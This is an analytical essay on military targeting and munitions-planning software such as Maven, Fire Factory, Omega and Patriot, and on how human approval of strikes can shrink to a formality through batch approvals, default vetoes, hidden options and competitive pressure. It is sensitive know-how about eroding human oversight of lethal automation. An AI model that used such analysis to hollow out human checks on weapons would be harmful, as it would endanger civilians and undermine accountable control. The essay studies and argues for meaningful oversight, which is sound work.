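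- $c$ is the commander's priority for the target, from 1 (highest) to 3.
- $q$ is the precedence given by whoever asked for the strike, from 1 (highest) to 30.
- $p$ is the chance that one weapon destroys one target, $w$ is the number of weapons, and $n$ is the number of targets in the group.
- $t$ is the flight time to the target in minutes.
- $f$ is the flight's remaining playtime in minutes. Less playtime gives a higher score, because it makes sense to use aircraft that will soon have to leave anyway.

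The program then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score, assigning at most one flight to each target and one target to each flight. Because it considers all the pairings together, it can find a higher total than the greedy method, which takes the best remaining pairing at each step.

The first factor ensures that the commander's priority always outweighs the requester's precedence, but distance can still outweigh the commander's priority. Suppose one flight could attack either of two targets, both with a precedence of 10. The first factor is 90 for a priority 1 target and 60 for a priority 2 target. Each extra minute of flying cuts the score by about 5%. If the priority 2 target is nine minutes closer and the pairings are otherwise equal, it scores higher. Some commanders would accept that trade and others wouldn't, but the 0.05 in the formula fixes it before any of them sees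 a recommendation. McLemore offers the formula as an example and invites changes to it, in the hope that the services will agree on a standard.

His main test was an imaginary conflict in Korea with five flights and four targets. The kill probabilities were made up, and the ranges of the air defences came from Wikipedia. RASP assigned F/A-18Fs to attack trucks, a Prowler to attack a missile site, and A-10s to attack a cave, but assigned no aircraft to a group of tanks. These choices look sensible, but they are little evidence that the scoring formula works, because only three pairings passed the initial checks and they didn't compete with each other. Any formula with positive scores would have chosen all three.

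In a second, more informative run, McLemore removed the missiles defending the cave, which made F-16s eligible to attack it. RASP switched from the A-10s to the F-16s, which scored 3,863 against the A-10s' 1, mainly because the F-16s had much less playtime left. RASP was also fast, taking 0.016 seconds on a problem with 100 flights and 100 targets.

A battle manager can force any pairing, and RASP will then find the best arrangement for the rest. McLemore thought removing the operator altogether would be a mistake, because needs change quickly and the parameters don't cover everything. RASP was still a prototype without a usable interface when he wrote.

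### Kropyva and Fire Factory

Ukrainian gunners have used a much simpler pairing tool, Kropyva, for years. The volunteer group Army SOS developed it in 2014 for artillery planning, and reportedly 90–95% of them use it, according to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Scouts enter a target's coordinates on an Android tablet. The application sends them to the nearest battery and does the ballistic calculations the crew needs to aim.

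Assigning each target to the nearest battery is a crude allocation rule. It saves time on the radio, but the nearest battery may be low on shells, or may be the only one in range of a more important target. Presumably the gunners can refuse the target or pass it on, since they still do the firing. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that it is unclear whether tools like this contain any AI or are conventional automation. The distinction hardly matters for who decides, because a fixed rule that picks the battery takes over that choice as much as a learned one would.

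Israel's Fire Factory covers more of the strike. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes one system that recommends targets for air strikes and a second, Fire Factory, that plans the strikes after the military has approved the targets. Fire Factory uses data about the approved targets to calculate munition loads, rank the targets, assign thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. In the terms used for the bridge, it covers the weapon, the platform and the timing.

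Human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans, according to an Israeli military official whom The Japan Times (2023) cites in its version of the same report. An operator reviewing a single target can consider whether it is lawful and useful. When a plan covers thousands of targets, the operator can reject it or change a few lines, but can't realistically work out whether a different ranking would have been better.

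The system was in service by then. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean studies institute in Barcelona, dates its first use in combat to the 2021 operations against Gaza. But the two press versions amount to a single piece of evidence, which rests on officials' descriptions of their own software. Neither version explains what Fire Factory is designed to maximise, or whether its calculation of munition loads includes harm to civilians.

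### Maven Smart System, from sensor to fire order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. By 2019, its archive from the Middle East exceeded 4 million hours. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, was supposed to review the footage first. This work later led to Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir.

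The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It draws partly on demonstrations and Palantir's unpublished documentation, so it is more informative about what the software can do than about how often staff follow its suggestions.

The process starts with gathering data. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before Maven, analysts moved between systems that didn't share data, sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

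In the next step, detection, computer-vision models search the images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes, which analysts confirm or reject. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. Detection affects every later step, even though it doesn't choose a weapon, because the person comparing options may never see an object that the models miss.

The user selects a target, and a recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft, launchers or other assets that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

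That list includes neither the chance of destroying the target nor the number of weapons needed. So the demonstrations show the software helping to choose a platform, while weaponeering seems to be done elsewhere. Classified versions may well do more.

CSIS describes the algorithm as ranking assets "for a given strike". If it handles strikes one at a time, it has the weakness of the greedy method, and a user who doesn't know what other targets need has no reason to pick the second asset on the list. RASP used made-up numbers, but it solved for all the pairings together. Public accounts of Maven don't establish whether it also solves for them together.

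The user approves the strike on the same screen. They pick an asset, give the order and watch the result through the sensor feeds. For artillery, the approved order goes out through AFATDS without anyone retyping it.

Officials emphasize that people make the decision to strike. After US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that people had double-checked its recommendations and made the decisions to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

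But the assurance concerns the final decision, and Maven has mostly changed the steps before it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from a detected target to a strike used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Those people had no authority over the strike, and copying coordinates by hand causes errors, but each of them had a chance to notice that something looked wrong. With one system, the person who approves the strike is more likely to be the only one who looks at the whole case. We can't tell from descriptions of Maven's functions whether this makes mistakes more or less common.

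### Language models inside Maven

Maven also includes large language models, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude so far, but Anthropic and the Pentagon are now disputing the terms of use.

Some of the uses are clerical and matter to planning mainly because they save time. One tool helps staff work through documents they upload. Another includes a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, and the model helps users apply them.

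Other software comes closer to making the decision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models and find patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency credited the language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures from Manson's book without explaining how they were measured.

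In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action, and moves parts of the chosen plan forward in the same window. A company blog post from March 2026 describes a working connection that sends detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which then suggests next steps.

A course of action covers more than a ranked list of launchers because it includes an idea of what the force should try to achieve, which is the second of the six choices and sometimes the first. The user can reject every proposal, but the options now come from a model, and nobody can inspect how it weighs the considerations, as in the German experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Maven also has a tool for building new functions with language models without writing code, so a headquarters can fairly easily add such a step to its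 own workflow, perhaps without anyone outside treating it as a new system.

### From a failed test to the Pentagon's default

Maven spread quickly. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that didn't go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and the corps later matched the output of a celebrated 2003 targeting cell with about a hundredth of the staff. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, its vendor, claims that the number has been doubling every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to about 80,000 users a year later. Every US combatant command and some NATO allies now use the system.

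In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a program of record, an approved program with its own budget line. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), his memo promised "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg's stated aim was to make "AI-enabled decisionmaking" the cornerstone of how the services connect their sensors, headquarters and weapons.

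Putting one platform at the centre was a deliberate, high-level choice, which matters for the claim that nobody ever decides on the transfer as a whole. But the decision concerned funding and organisation and didn't settle which recommendations a person may accept without checking. Units continue to add functions one by one.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the software is spreading beyond finding targets into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. Stanley told a conference in September that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

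Such a picture would inform the sixth choice, what to keep in reserve. Suppose a force has 900 missiles of one type and receives two more each day (invented numbers). Over 90 days it can fire 1,080, or 12 a day. If it fires 30 a day, it runs out in about 32 days. Software can keep this calculation up to date for every type of munition in every depot, which staff with spreadsheets cannot. The people ordering strikes could then at least see how today's strikes reduce what is left for later.

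Turning the picture into advice is harder. To recommend a cheaper bomb today so that a missile is available in week ten, a program needs an estimate of what will be needed in week ten. A planner can enter that estimate as an assumption, or the program can project it from recent use, which may simply extend current habits into the future. Stanley described a need, and Defense One doesn't report a finished tool that meets it.

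### Omega, on the vendor's account

Smack Technologies, an American company, says its Omega software already plans over this kind of period. All the details come from the company, whose chief executive, Andy Markoff, gave Military Times an interview and a 14-minute demonstration video that Smack normally reserves for generals.

Markoff, a former Marine Raider, traces the idea to Mosul in 2016. His unit faced thousands of potential targets and never had enough munitions, so he constantly worked out in his head whether to use a weapon or keep it for a target that might appear later. This is the same problem as the spare weapon in the earlier example.

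In the demonstration, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects factors such as units and boundaries. Omega then generates high-level plans and detailed workflows, with several options and the advantages and drawbacks of each. The commander adjusts the plans. Once operations begin, the plan can change with new intelligence, stock lists or weather forecasts. Markoff says people sometimes take a month to build this kind of long-range plan.

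He describes the goal as choosing which targets to strike, and in what order, over a month or two to wear down an enemy force systematically. This goes well beyond Maven's ranking of assets. Those choices depend on a theory of how the enemy will break down, so a program that proposes the sequence is also proposing a theory. Markoff compares the problem to Amazon's deliveries, but Amazon doesn't have to decide what to deliver or where, because its customers have already chosen.

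Smack has contracts with three branches of the US military, expects to have contracts with all six by the end of the year, and is moving from prototypes to production. It has offered no independent test of Omega's plans. A demonstration on the company's own scenario can show that Omega's output looks like a staff plan, as Markoff says it is meant to, but not whether the plan is good.

### Resupply software that does not exist yet

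Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect an ammunition bottleneck and propose extending Maven to keep the guns supplied. They say the complete system doesn't exist. Its four parts are at different stages of development.

The first is a forecast of how much ammunition the guns will need. Maven already has the most important input, the list of current and developing targets. The second is how much ammunition each unit has, has fired, and expects to need over the next three days. LOG TAK, an Army software project, is developing digital replacements for the units' current stock reports, but someone would still have to connect them to Maven.

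The third part, the order for more ammunition, is only a proposal. Staff now check the units' figures, find out what the supply points have, and write the order by hand. Maven would need live information on supply units and depots, similar to what it already has on the guns. It could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send at any time.

The last is a delivery plan, which needs a live map of usable and reasonably safe routes. Army engineers are developing tools for this kind of mapping, but nobody has yet connected them to Maven or built the planner that would assign trucks to loads.

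Ordering shells is probably the most routine decision discussed here, but it affects later choices about the use of force. If Maven orders shells for the targets already in its database, the batteries near those targets will be well stocked, and a program that ranks batteries by availability will tend to favour them. A commander who wants to shift the attack elsewhere may find that the ammunition has gone to support the old plan. The software would have made some targets easier to attack than others, even though it never chose a target.

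| System | Choice it supports | Last human action |
|---|---|---|
| BATTLE (prototype) | Which weapons go to which targets | The fire control officer assigns the guns |
| TBMCS (in service) | Mostly turning a finished air plan into orders | Staff issue the order, and squadrons plan and fly the missions |
| AFATDS (in service) | Getting target assignments and fire orders to the guns | With Maven, a person approves the order and soldiers carry it out |
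| RASP (prototype) | Which flight attacks which late target | The battle manager accepts or overrides the pairing and sends the flight |
| Kropyva (in service) | Which battery receives a target, and how to aim | The gunners fire |
| Fire Factory (in service) | Munition loads, target ranking, aircraft and schedule | Operators approve the raid plan, having approved the targets earlier |
| Maven Smart System (in service) | Which objects to examine, and which asset to use | The user selects an asset and orders the strike |
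| Omega (entering production, on the vendor's account) | Which targets to strike, with what and in what order, over weeks | The commander adjusts and adopts a plan |
| Ammunition resupply in Maven (proposed) | How much to order and how to deliver it | The commander reviews and sends the order |

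## When does advice become delegation?

Each of those nine systems leaves the last step to a person, but that person may decide a lot or very little. A choice is delegated when the software's output takes effect without a person making that choice afresh. In a single approval, a person can therefore decide on the target themselves and delegate the choice of bomb.

### Ten levels, four kinds of work

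Engineers had a vocabulary for this long before military AI became a public issue. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of underwater machines that people operate from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their version, in paraphrase:

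| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then reports to the person |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
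| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

When officials promise that a human approves every strike, they are usually describing level 5, where the software acts only if a person approves. A person can also stop a strike at level 6, but the software goes ahead if the person does nothing. Suppose software proposes 40 strikes an hour and an officer has time to examine 30 of them (the numbers are invented). The other ten lapse at level 5 but go ahead unexamined at level 6. The number of unexamined strikes at level 6 rises with the workload, even if nobody changes the settings.

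The levels rank formal authority but don't account for how long a person has to decide. An officer with ten minutes to veto a strike may have more control than one with two seconds to approve it. ARI, a policy group in Washington, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exclusions for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to check a collateral damage estimate.

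A single automation rating also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, so Parasuraman and colleagues rated four kinds of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ukraine's Kropyva rates low on gathering, because scouts find the targets, and higher on choosing, because a fixed rule picks the battery. In Maven, models do much of the searching. People do the firing in both systems. But if the "tank" is really a tractor, the Ukrainian scout has had a chance to see that in person, while Maven's user may have only a yellow box and the image inside it.

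Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to set the level of automation for each kind of work by its effects on people, such as their workload, their grasp of the situation and the loss of their skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the software is and how serious a mistake would be. By these criteria, it can be sensible for one system to have a high level for gathering information and a low one for choosing. This is less safe than it sounds because each kind of work depends on the one before it. If a model fails to identify a hospital, everyone who relies on it may choose carefully but with the wrong information.

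### What an approval covers

An early test of Maven's software shows the simplest arrangement, in which the software makes one recommendation and asks people to confirm it. In the summer of 2020, at an Army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target. Soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The soldiers could check the identification by looking at the picture, but confirming it did not settle whether rockets were the right weapon or whether to save them for something else. In a real strike, unless someone approved those choices separately, the software and its settings would have made them.

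Approving a batch stretches one decision over many choices. Suppose an officer has 40 minutes to approve a plan with 80 strikes. That is 30 seconds for each, so she examines ten at random and gives them four minutes apiece. If four of the 80 are bad, the chance that her sample misses all four is

$$\frac{70 \times 69 \times 68 \times 67}{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77} \approx 0.58$$

She has made a real decision in choosing this plan over no plan. For the 70 strikes she didn't open, she has delegated to the software every decision that nobody had already made. As officials describe Israel's Fire Factory, operators have already approved each target, so a batch approval would mainly delegate the choice of munition, aircraft and timing.

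Thresholds move the human decision to an earlier time. On Monday, a commander might order the nearest battery to fire whenever the software detects a rocket launcher with at least 90% confidence, more than 500 metres from any listed building. On Tuesday, the battery fires at a launcher that meets those conditions. The commander chose the type of target and the conditions, but left the software to choose this launcher at this moment. That is delegation even if she thought hard about the rule, because she didn't know on Monday that refugees would camp beside the road that night.

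The same kind of rule can be harmless. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation software notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. If the rule only triggers a notification, someone still has to decide what to do. Changing the notification to a fire order might take a programmer very little work, and the rule itself would look the same.

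An officer can delegate a choice even at level 3 if the recommender hides the options it rejected. Suppose a program finds 30 ways to attack the bridge and shows the three fastest. The officer compares them carefully and picks one. A smaller bomb on a slower aircraft would have spared the houses on the east bank, but it ranked ninth, so the officer never saw it. The only person who may have decided that speed mattered more than the houses is whoever wrote the ranking rule. Listing the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them would help with 30 options, but much less with the millions of combinations in a large plan. Some hiding is therefore unavoidable, so it matters a great deal who sets the filter.

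The hardest case comes from Palantir. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports conversations that the defence publisher Janes had with the company in May 2026. A Palantir representative described the platform sending a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Janes understood that parts of the platform can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targets and pass them on.

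On the scale, the pilot's part is level 5, because nothing happens until the pilot releases the missile. Pilots have long dropped bombs on coordinates that other people worked out, and a pilot who attacks the bridge under the Air Tasking Order doesn't redo the weaponeering or the legal review either. But analysts, weaponeers, lawyers and a commander have all worked on that target before takeoff. With the Link 16 message, the pilot's confirmation is worth about as much as the checks that came before it. If the only earlier check was a soldier tapping a tablet, the soldier and the pilot may each reasonably assume that the other has a better view. The pilot decides whether to fire now, and can refuse, but has mostly accepted the choice of target from elsewhere.

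This is a vendor's description of its own product. The representative called it an automated strike "that works", which leaves open how often it worked, against what, and how much the pilot could see. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. The customer therefore chooses the level of automation, at least in part.

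### Aegis and Patriot

Navies and armies accepted much higher levels of automation for air defence decades ago, with the automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and, as ARI notes, the Phalanx ship-defence gun. They did so because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond when several missiles are skimming the sea towards it.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, describes the Navy's practice in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis crews prepare "doctrine statements", rules for treating radar tracks according to features such as speed, altitude and heading. The ship's captain decides which rules to activate and how much automation to allow, from manual control up to a mode that fires on its own at any track that matches the rules. The missiles cannot launch until the crew turns a physical switch. Like the commander's order about rocket launchers,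 this is a threshold set in advance, but the person who set it is on the ship, monitoring the same airspace, and can switch it off.

Keeping the decision with people didn't prevent the worst accident involving the Aegis combat system. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

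Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain Patriot's two modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without the operator. The crew sets the mode under orders from above. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in two shootdowns. The errors began in the machine both times, but the amount of human control differed.

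On 23 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad. It also found that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its full communications, so its crew had little outside information. Their training had prepared them poorly for false alarms.

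On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and because the battery was in auto-fire mode, they fired without a further order.

Both engagements began with a wrong classification, although a person approved the one against the Tornado and nobody specifically approved the one against the F/A-18. If only the automation of the action itself mattered, the Tornado should have been much safer than the F/A-18. The approval step gave the Tornado's crew one more chance, but the people approving had little to go on besides the software's own classification.

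The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, so the automation had done its job. But coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in the same war. If a classifier mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would then shoot down friendly aircraft, even though the classifier identified 99.99% of flights correctly.

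The board criticised an operating style that was largely automatic and relied on crews trained to trust the software. It thought this style suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between units. The Army later revised both the software and the training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people need much deeper expertise than routine crew training provides to supervise such a system properly.

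Aegis and Patriot show that armed forces will hand over even the decision to fire if the alternative is being too slow to survive. The transfer can be partly undone, since a captain can switch off an automatic mode in a moment and an army can give its crews a larger role after an accident. But the automatic modes remain, because a crew still can't respond to a salvo of missiles by hand.

Planning software may be harder to reverse than a Patriot battery's automatic mode, because there may no longer be enough people who can do the work by hand. A Patriot battery in manual mode still has a crew at the console. The XVIII Airborne Corps matched an older targeting cell with about a hundredth of the staff, so returning to the old method would mean finding and training the other 99%.

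The old systems are also a limited precedent because of how they were programmed. ARI points out that Aegis and Patriot follow explicit rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. In the Tornado case, investigators could examine the classification criteria and judged them too broad. A model that learned to recognise targets from examples has no such list to examine, and ARI warns that its accuracy can drop unpredictably in conditions that differ from its training.

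### Where the line between adviser and weapon blurs

In principle, the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is clear. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by who makes the particular decision. An autonomous weapon applies a general decision that people made earlier, such as a list of target types, to particular objects during the attack. With decision-support software, the user makes the particular decision. The weapon operates only while the mission is under way, whereas the software can also help with target lists, choice of weapon and damage assessment.

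An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle will attack the bus unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms no one until a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for the weapon therefore include limits on where, for how long and against what it operates, and a way to switch it off. The main safeguard for the software is a user who can challenge a wrong output, but this is of little use if users fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

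The same equipment can be used for either advice or delegation. Using Patriot's two modes as their example, Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's function can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command. They recommend examining the conditions under which it operates in each role, what the hardware and software make possible (including any connection to a weapon), and who must authorise what. On this approach, the Palantir platform in the Janes example is decision support as long as the pilot's release remains a separate act. Its connection to the fire-control computer makes it capable of more, which is easy to overlook if one considers only how people use it today.

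Wood and colleagues argue that advice can replace more of a person's judgement than a weapon does. Software that nominates targets lets people offload the decision about who might live or die, even though they formally still make it. They think many autonomous weapons raise this worry less, because a person has already chosen the target or the narrow conditions for an attack. They call two such arrangements "last mile" autonomy. In one, a missile makes the final selection within limits set by its operators, such as the American LRASM, which can pick out a particular ship in a group. In the other, a drone can finish its attack if jamming cuts the link to its operator, as some Ukrainian models can.

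Suppose a drone operator locks on to a tank she sees on her screen, and the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself. She has used an autonomous function, but she chose the target. An officer who approves the 50th name on a ranked list has used only decision support, but he may have chosen almost nothing, so his case is probably the more worrying example of delegation.

Wood and colleagues see reliability as the main problem for weapons with last-mile autonomy. They question whether 800,000 training images are enough for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, because that many frames would make a film of less than ten hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since selected still images can differ from one another far more than consecutive frames. But it is the right sort of question for a weapon that captures a target without its operator. For a program that proposes targets,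 we would also have to ask how the proposal affects the person who reads it.

Whether software counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon also matters for contracts. According to CSIS, Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon restricted the use of its Claude model for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the company refused in 2026 to remove that restriction. Press reports describe the Pentagon using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. That use is compatible with the restriction if Maven counts as decision support, because a restriction on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that helps prepare strikes for people to approve, however much of the preparation it does.

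### Is Maven a weapon system?

People disagree about whether Maven is itself a weapon. When the journalist Katrina Manson asked General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander who had led the XVIII Airborne Corps, he replied, "Oh, absolutely," and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". WIRED published the exchange, and the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya summarises it.

Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, agrees with him. A former Navy fire control officer who once had the authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, she told Manson that soldiers who make lethal decisions through Maven should train as they would for a weapon system. Operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how the equipment could fail before they were allowed to use it. Maven had no formal training programme after more than five years of use, according to Hvylya, although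 the Army began to build it into training in March 2026.

The Pentagon has long maintained that Maven is not a weapon. Palantir officials argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet doesn't release a munition. A defence expert Manson consulted called this "a distinction without a difference". Some targeting specialists agree with the Pentagon that Maven is not a weapon, but concede that people have unofficially used it for targeting.

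Palantir is right about who releases the munition. In the Janes example the pilot does, and in the artillery arrangement soldiers at the guns carry out the order. The expert's remark goes too far if the pilot has the time and information to refuse, and is about right if the pilot has neither. But this dispute is mostly about whether Maven is an *autonomous* weapon, a narrower question than the one Donahue answered. The computer that aims a tank's gun is part of a weapon system although it never decides to fire. Maven could likewise be both decision support and part of a weapon system.

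Classifying software as a weapon affects its testing, training and oversight, including the legal review that new weapons require. There is a reasonable case against applying all of these to the whole platform, because much of what Maven does is clerical. Putting every new supply report through weapons testing would be slow and would protect nobody. It would make more sense to classify by function and apply a weapon's scrutiny only to the parts that find targets, rank launchers and transmit orders. But a part's function can change. A stock report becomes part of targeting as soon as a program uses it to rank launchers, and someone would have to notice the change.

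Training can improve before anyone decides whether the software counts as a weapon, but what it teaches matters. Patriot crews in 2003 were fully trained on a system that everyone agreed was a weapon, and they had learned, in part, to trust it.

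## What is the argument that tactical choices will pass to machines step by step?

According to the step-by-step argument, machines will eventually make routine tactical choices in practice, and people will make them only formally. A retired colonel, three researchers and a four-star general have made similar predictions, though they differ on what will drive the change and how far it will go.

### From operator to "killswitch operator"

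Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, gave an early version of this argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, which *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly, published in 2001 and again in 2011. The Dish's *The Robots Are Coming* (2009) reproduces a passage in which P. W. Singer, a writer on military robots, sums up Adams's view that the person "in the loop" is becoming a supervisor who steps in only if the system malfunctions. Adams expects that even a supervisor won't be able to keep up, because the coming weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and will make battle too complex for people to direct. He concludes that new technology is leading armed forces into a situation that they may not want and probably can't escape.

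According to Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009), US forces went into Iraq with a handful of drones in the air and had more than 5,300 by January 2009. But Adams's reasons all concern conditions in battle. They would apply equally to a force that automated everything at once, so they don't explain why the change should be gradual.

Feldman, Dant and Massey argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) that if the software works, pressure to let it do more is inevitable. They write that continued success pushes the person out of the loop, first into a supervisory role and finally into that of a "killswitch operator", who monitors an autonomous weapon that is always on.

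They illustrate the early stage with an air defence crew. A large, slow aircraft is approaching on what looks like a hostile course. It identifies itself as civilian, but the enemy has faked such signals before. The software could declare the aircraft hostile, declare it friendly, rank several recommendations, or just show the raw data. Ranked recommendations seem best for keeping a person in charge. But if the top one is right often enough, the crew will start picking it without reading the rest, especially when short of time, and so become a "rubber stamp".

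Feldman and colleagues suggest having "mentors", people the users know, train the software for each deployment, so that users can trace a ranking back to someone. This might help a crew judge how far to trust the ranking, but the crew would have no more time to check it.

In the later stages, people train the system between battles, then choose only where and for how long it may act, and finally study its records after the fighting. Even using the kill switch becomes risky, because an enemy's AI might exploit the shutdown.

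Feldman and colleagues base this argument on earlier work on trust in automation and on an analogy with unarmed combat, in which fighters size each other up and then strike by reflex. They ran no experiment, and they were writing about weapons that fire, whereas most munitions planning happens hours or days before anyone fires. They also claim that once any handoff occurs, people should generally assume the transfer of control is total. That may be a prudent assumption for a designer, but it is wrong as a description, even for weapons, because an officer can let software choose the bomb and still refuse the target.

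*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), quotes General Donahue's forecast to Manson that "all this stuff will become automated." It also quotes the reason he gave her after returning from Ukraine: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." Donahue knew Maven well because his corps had used it to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, and he had also championed it. He gave no date in either remark, and did not make clear whether "all this stuff" extends beyond Maven's tasks of finding targets and sending them to weapons.

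Writers on catastrophic risks from AI make a broader argument that covers companies as well as armies. They argue that competition rushes each organisation into giving AI systems more power to decide, until people no longer control their own future.

### Five premises

Put together, these statements give an argument with five premises:

1. Software comes to match staff on a routine choice, such as which gun should fire at which target.
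2. Each transfer is small and has a justification of its own.
3. Rivals who automate act faster, so a force that waits pays for it.
4. Human approval shrinks to a formality.
5. No later step differs enough from the one before it to be a natural stopping place.

People draw several conclusions from these premises, and few of the conclusions need all five.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
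| Software takes over some routine choices | Software that matches staff, and some reason to use it |
| People approve everything but decide little | Approval that has become a formality |
| Nobody ever decides on the whole transfer | Small steps with separate justifications |
| Forces abolish the approval itself | Approval that has become a formality, and a shortage of time or staff |
| Choices that aren't routine follow | Software that also matches staff where nobody agrees on what counts as success, or speed so valuable that worse choices still win |
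| No force can avoid any of this | Rivals who punish delay at every step, and no stopping place that anyone can hold |

An army with no rivals could reach the first four conclusions just by trying to save on staff. Rivalry matters mainly for the last two, and most of the disagreement is about those.

Rivalry also complicates the idea that each step is justified. Suppose two armies can each keep or drop a human check on pairings, and the outcomes have invented scores. If both keep it, each scores 3. If only one drops it, that army scores 4 because it is faster, and the other scores 1. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other and both make more mistakes, so each scores 2. An army therefore gains a point by dropping the check whatever the other does, but if both drop it, both are worse off than if they had kept it.

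Feldman and colleagues call full automation inevitable "barring regulation by treaty", so they can still recommend prohibition. A treaty could change the scores. If an army lost two points for breaking it, keeping the check would be the better choice whatever the other side did. But the other side would have to be able to detect the breach, and a missing check inside a command post is much harder to see than a missile silo.

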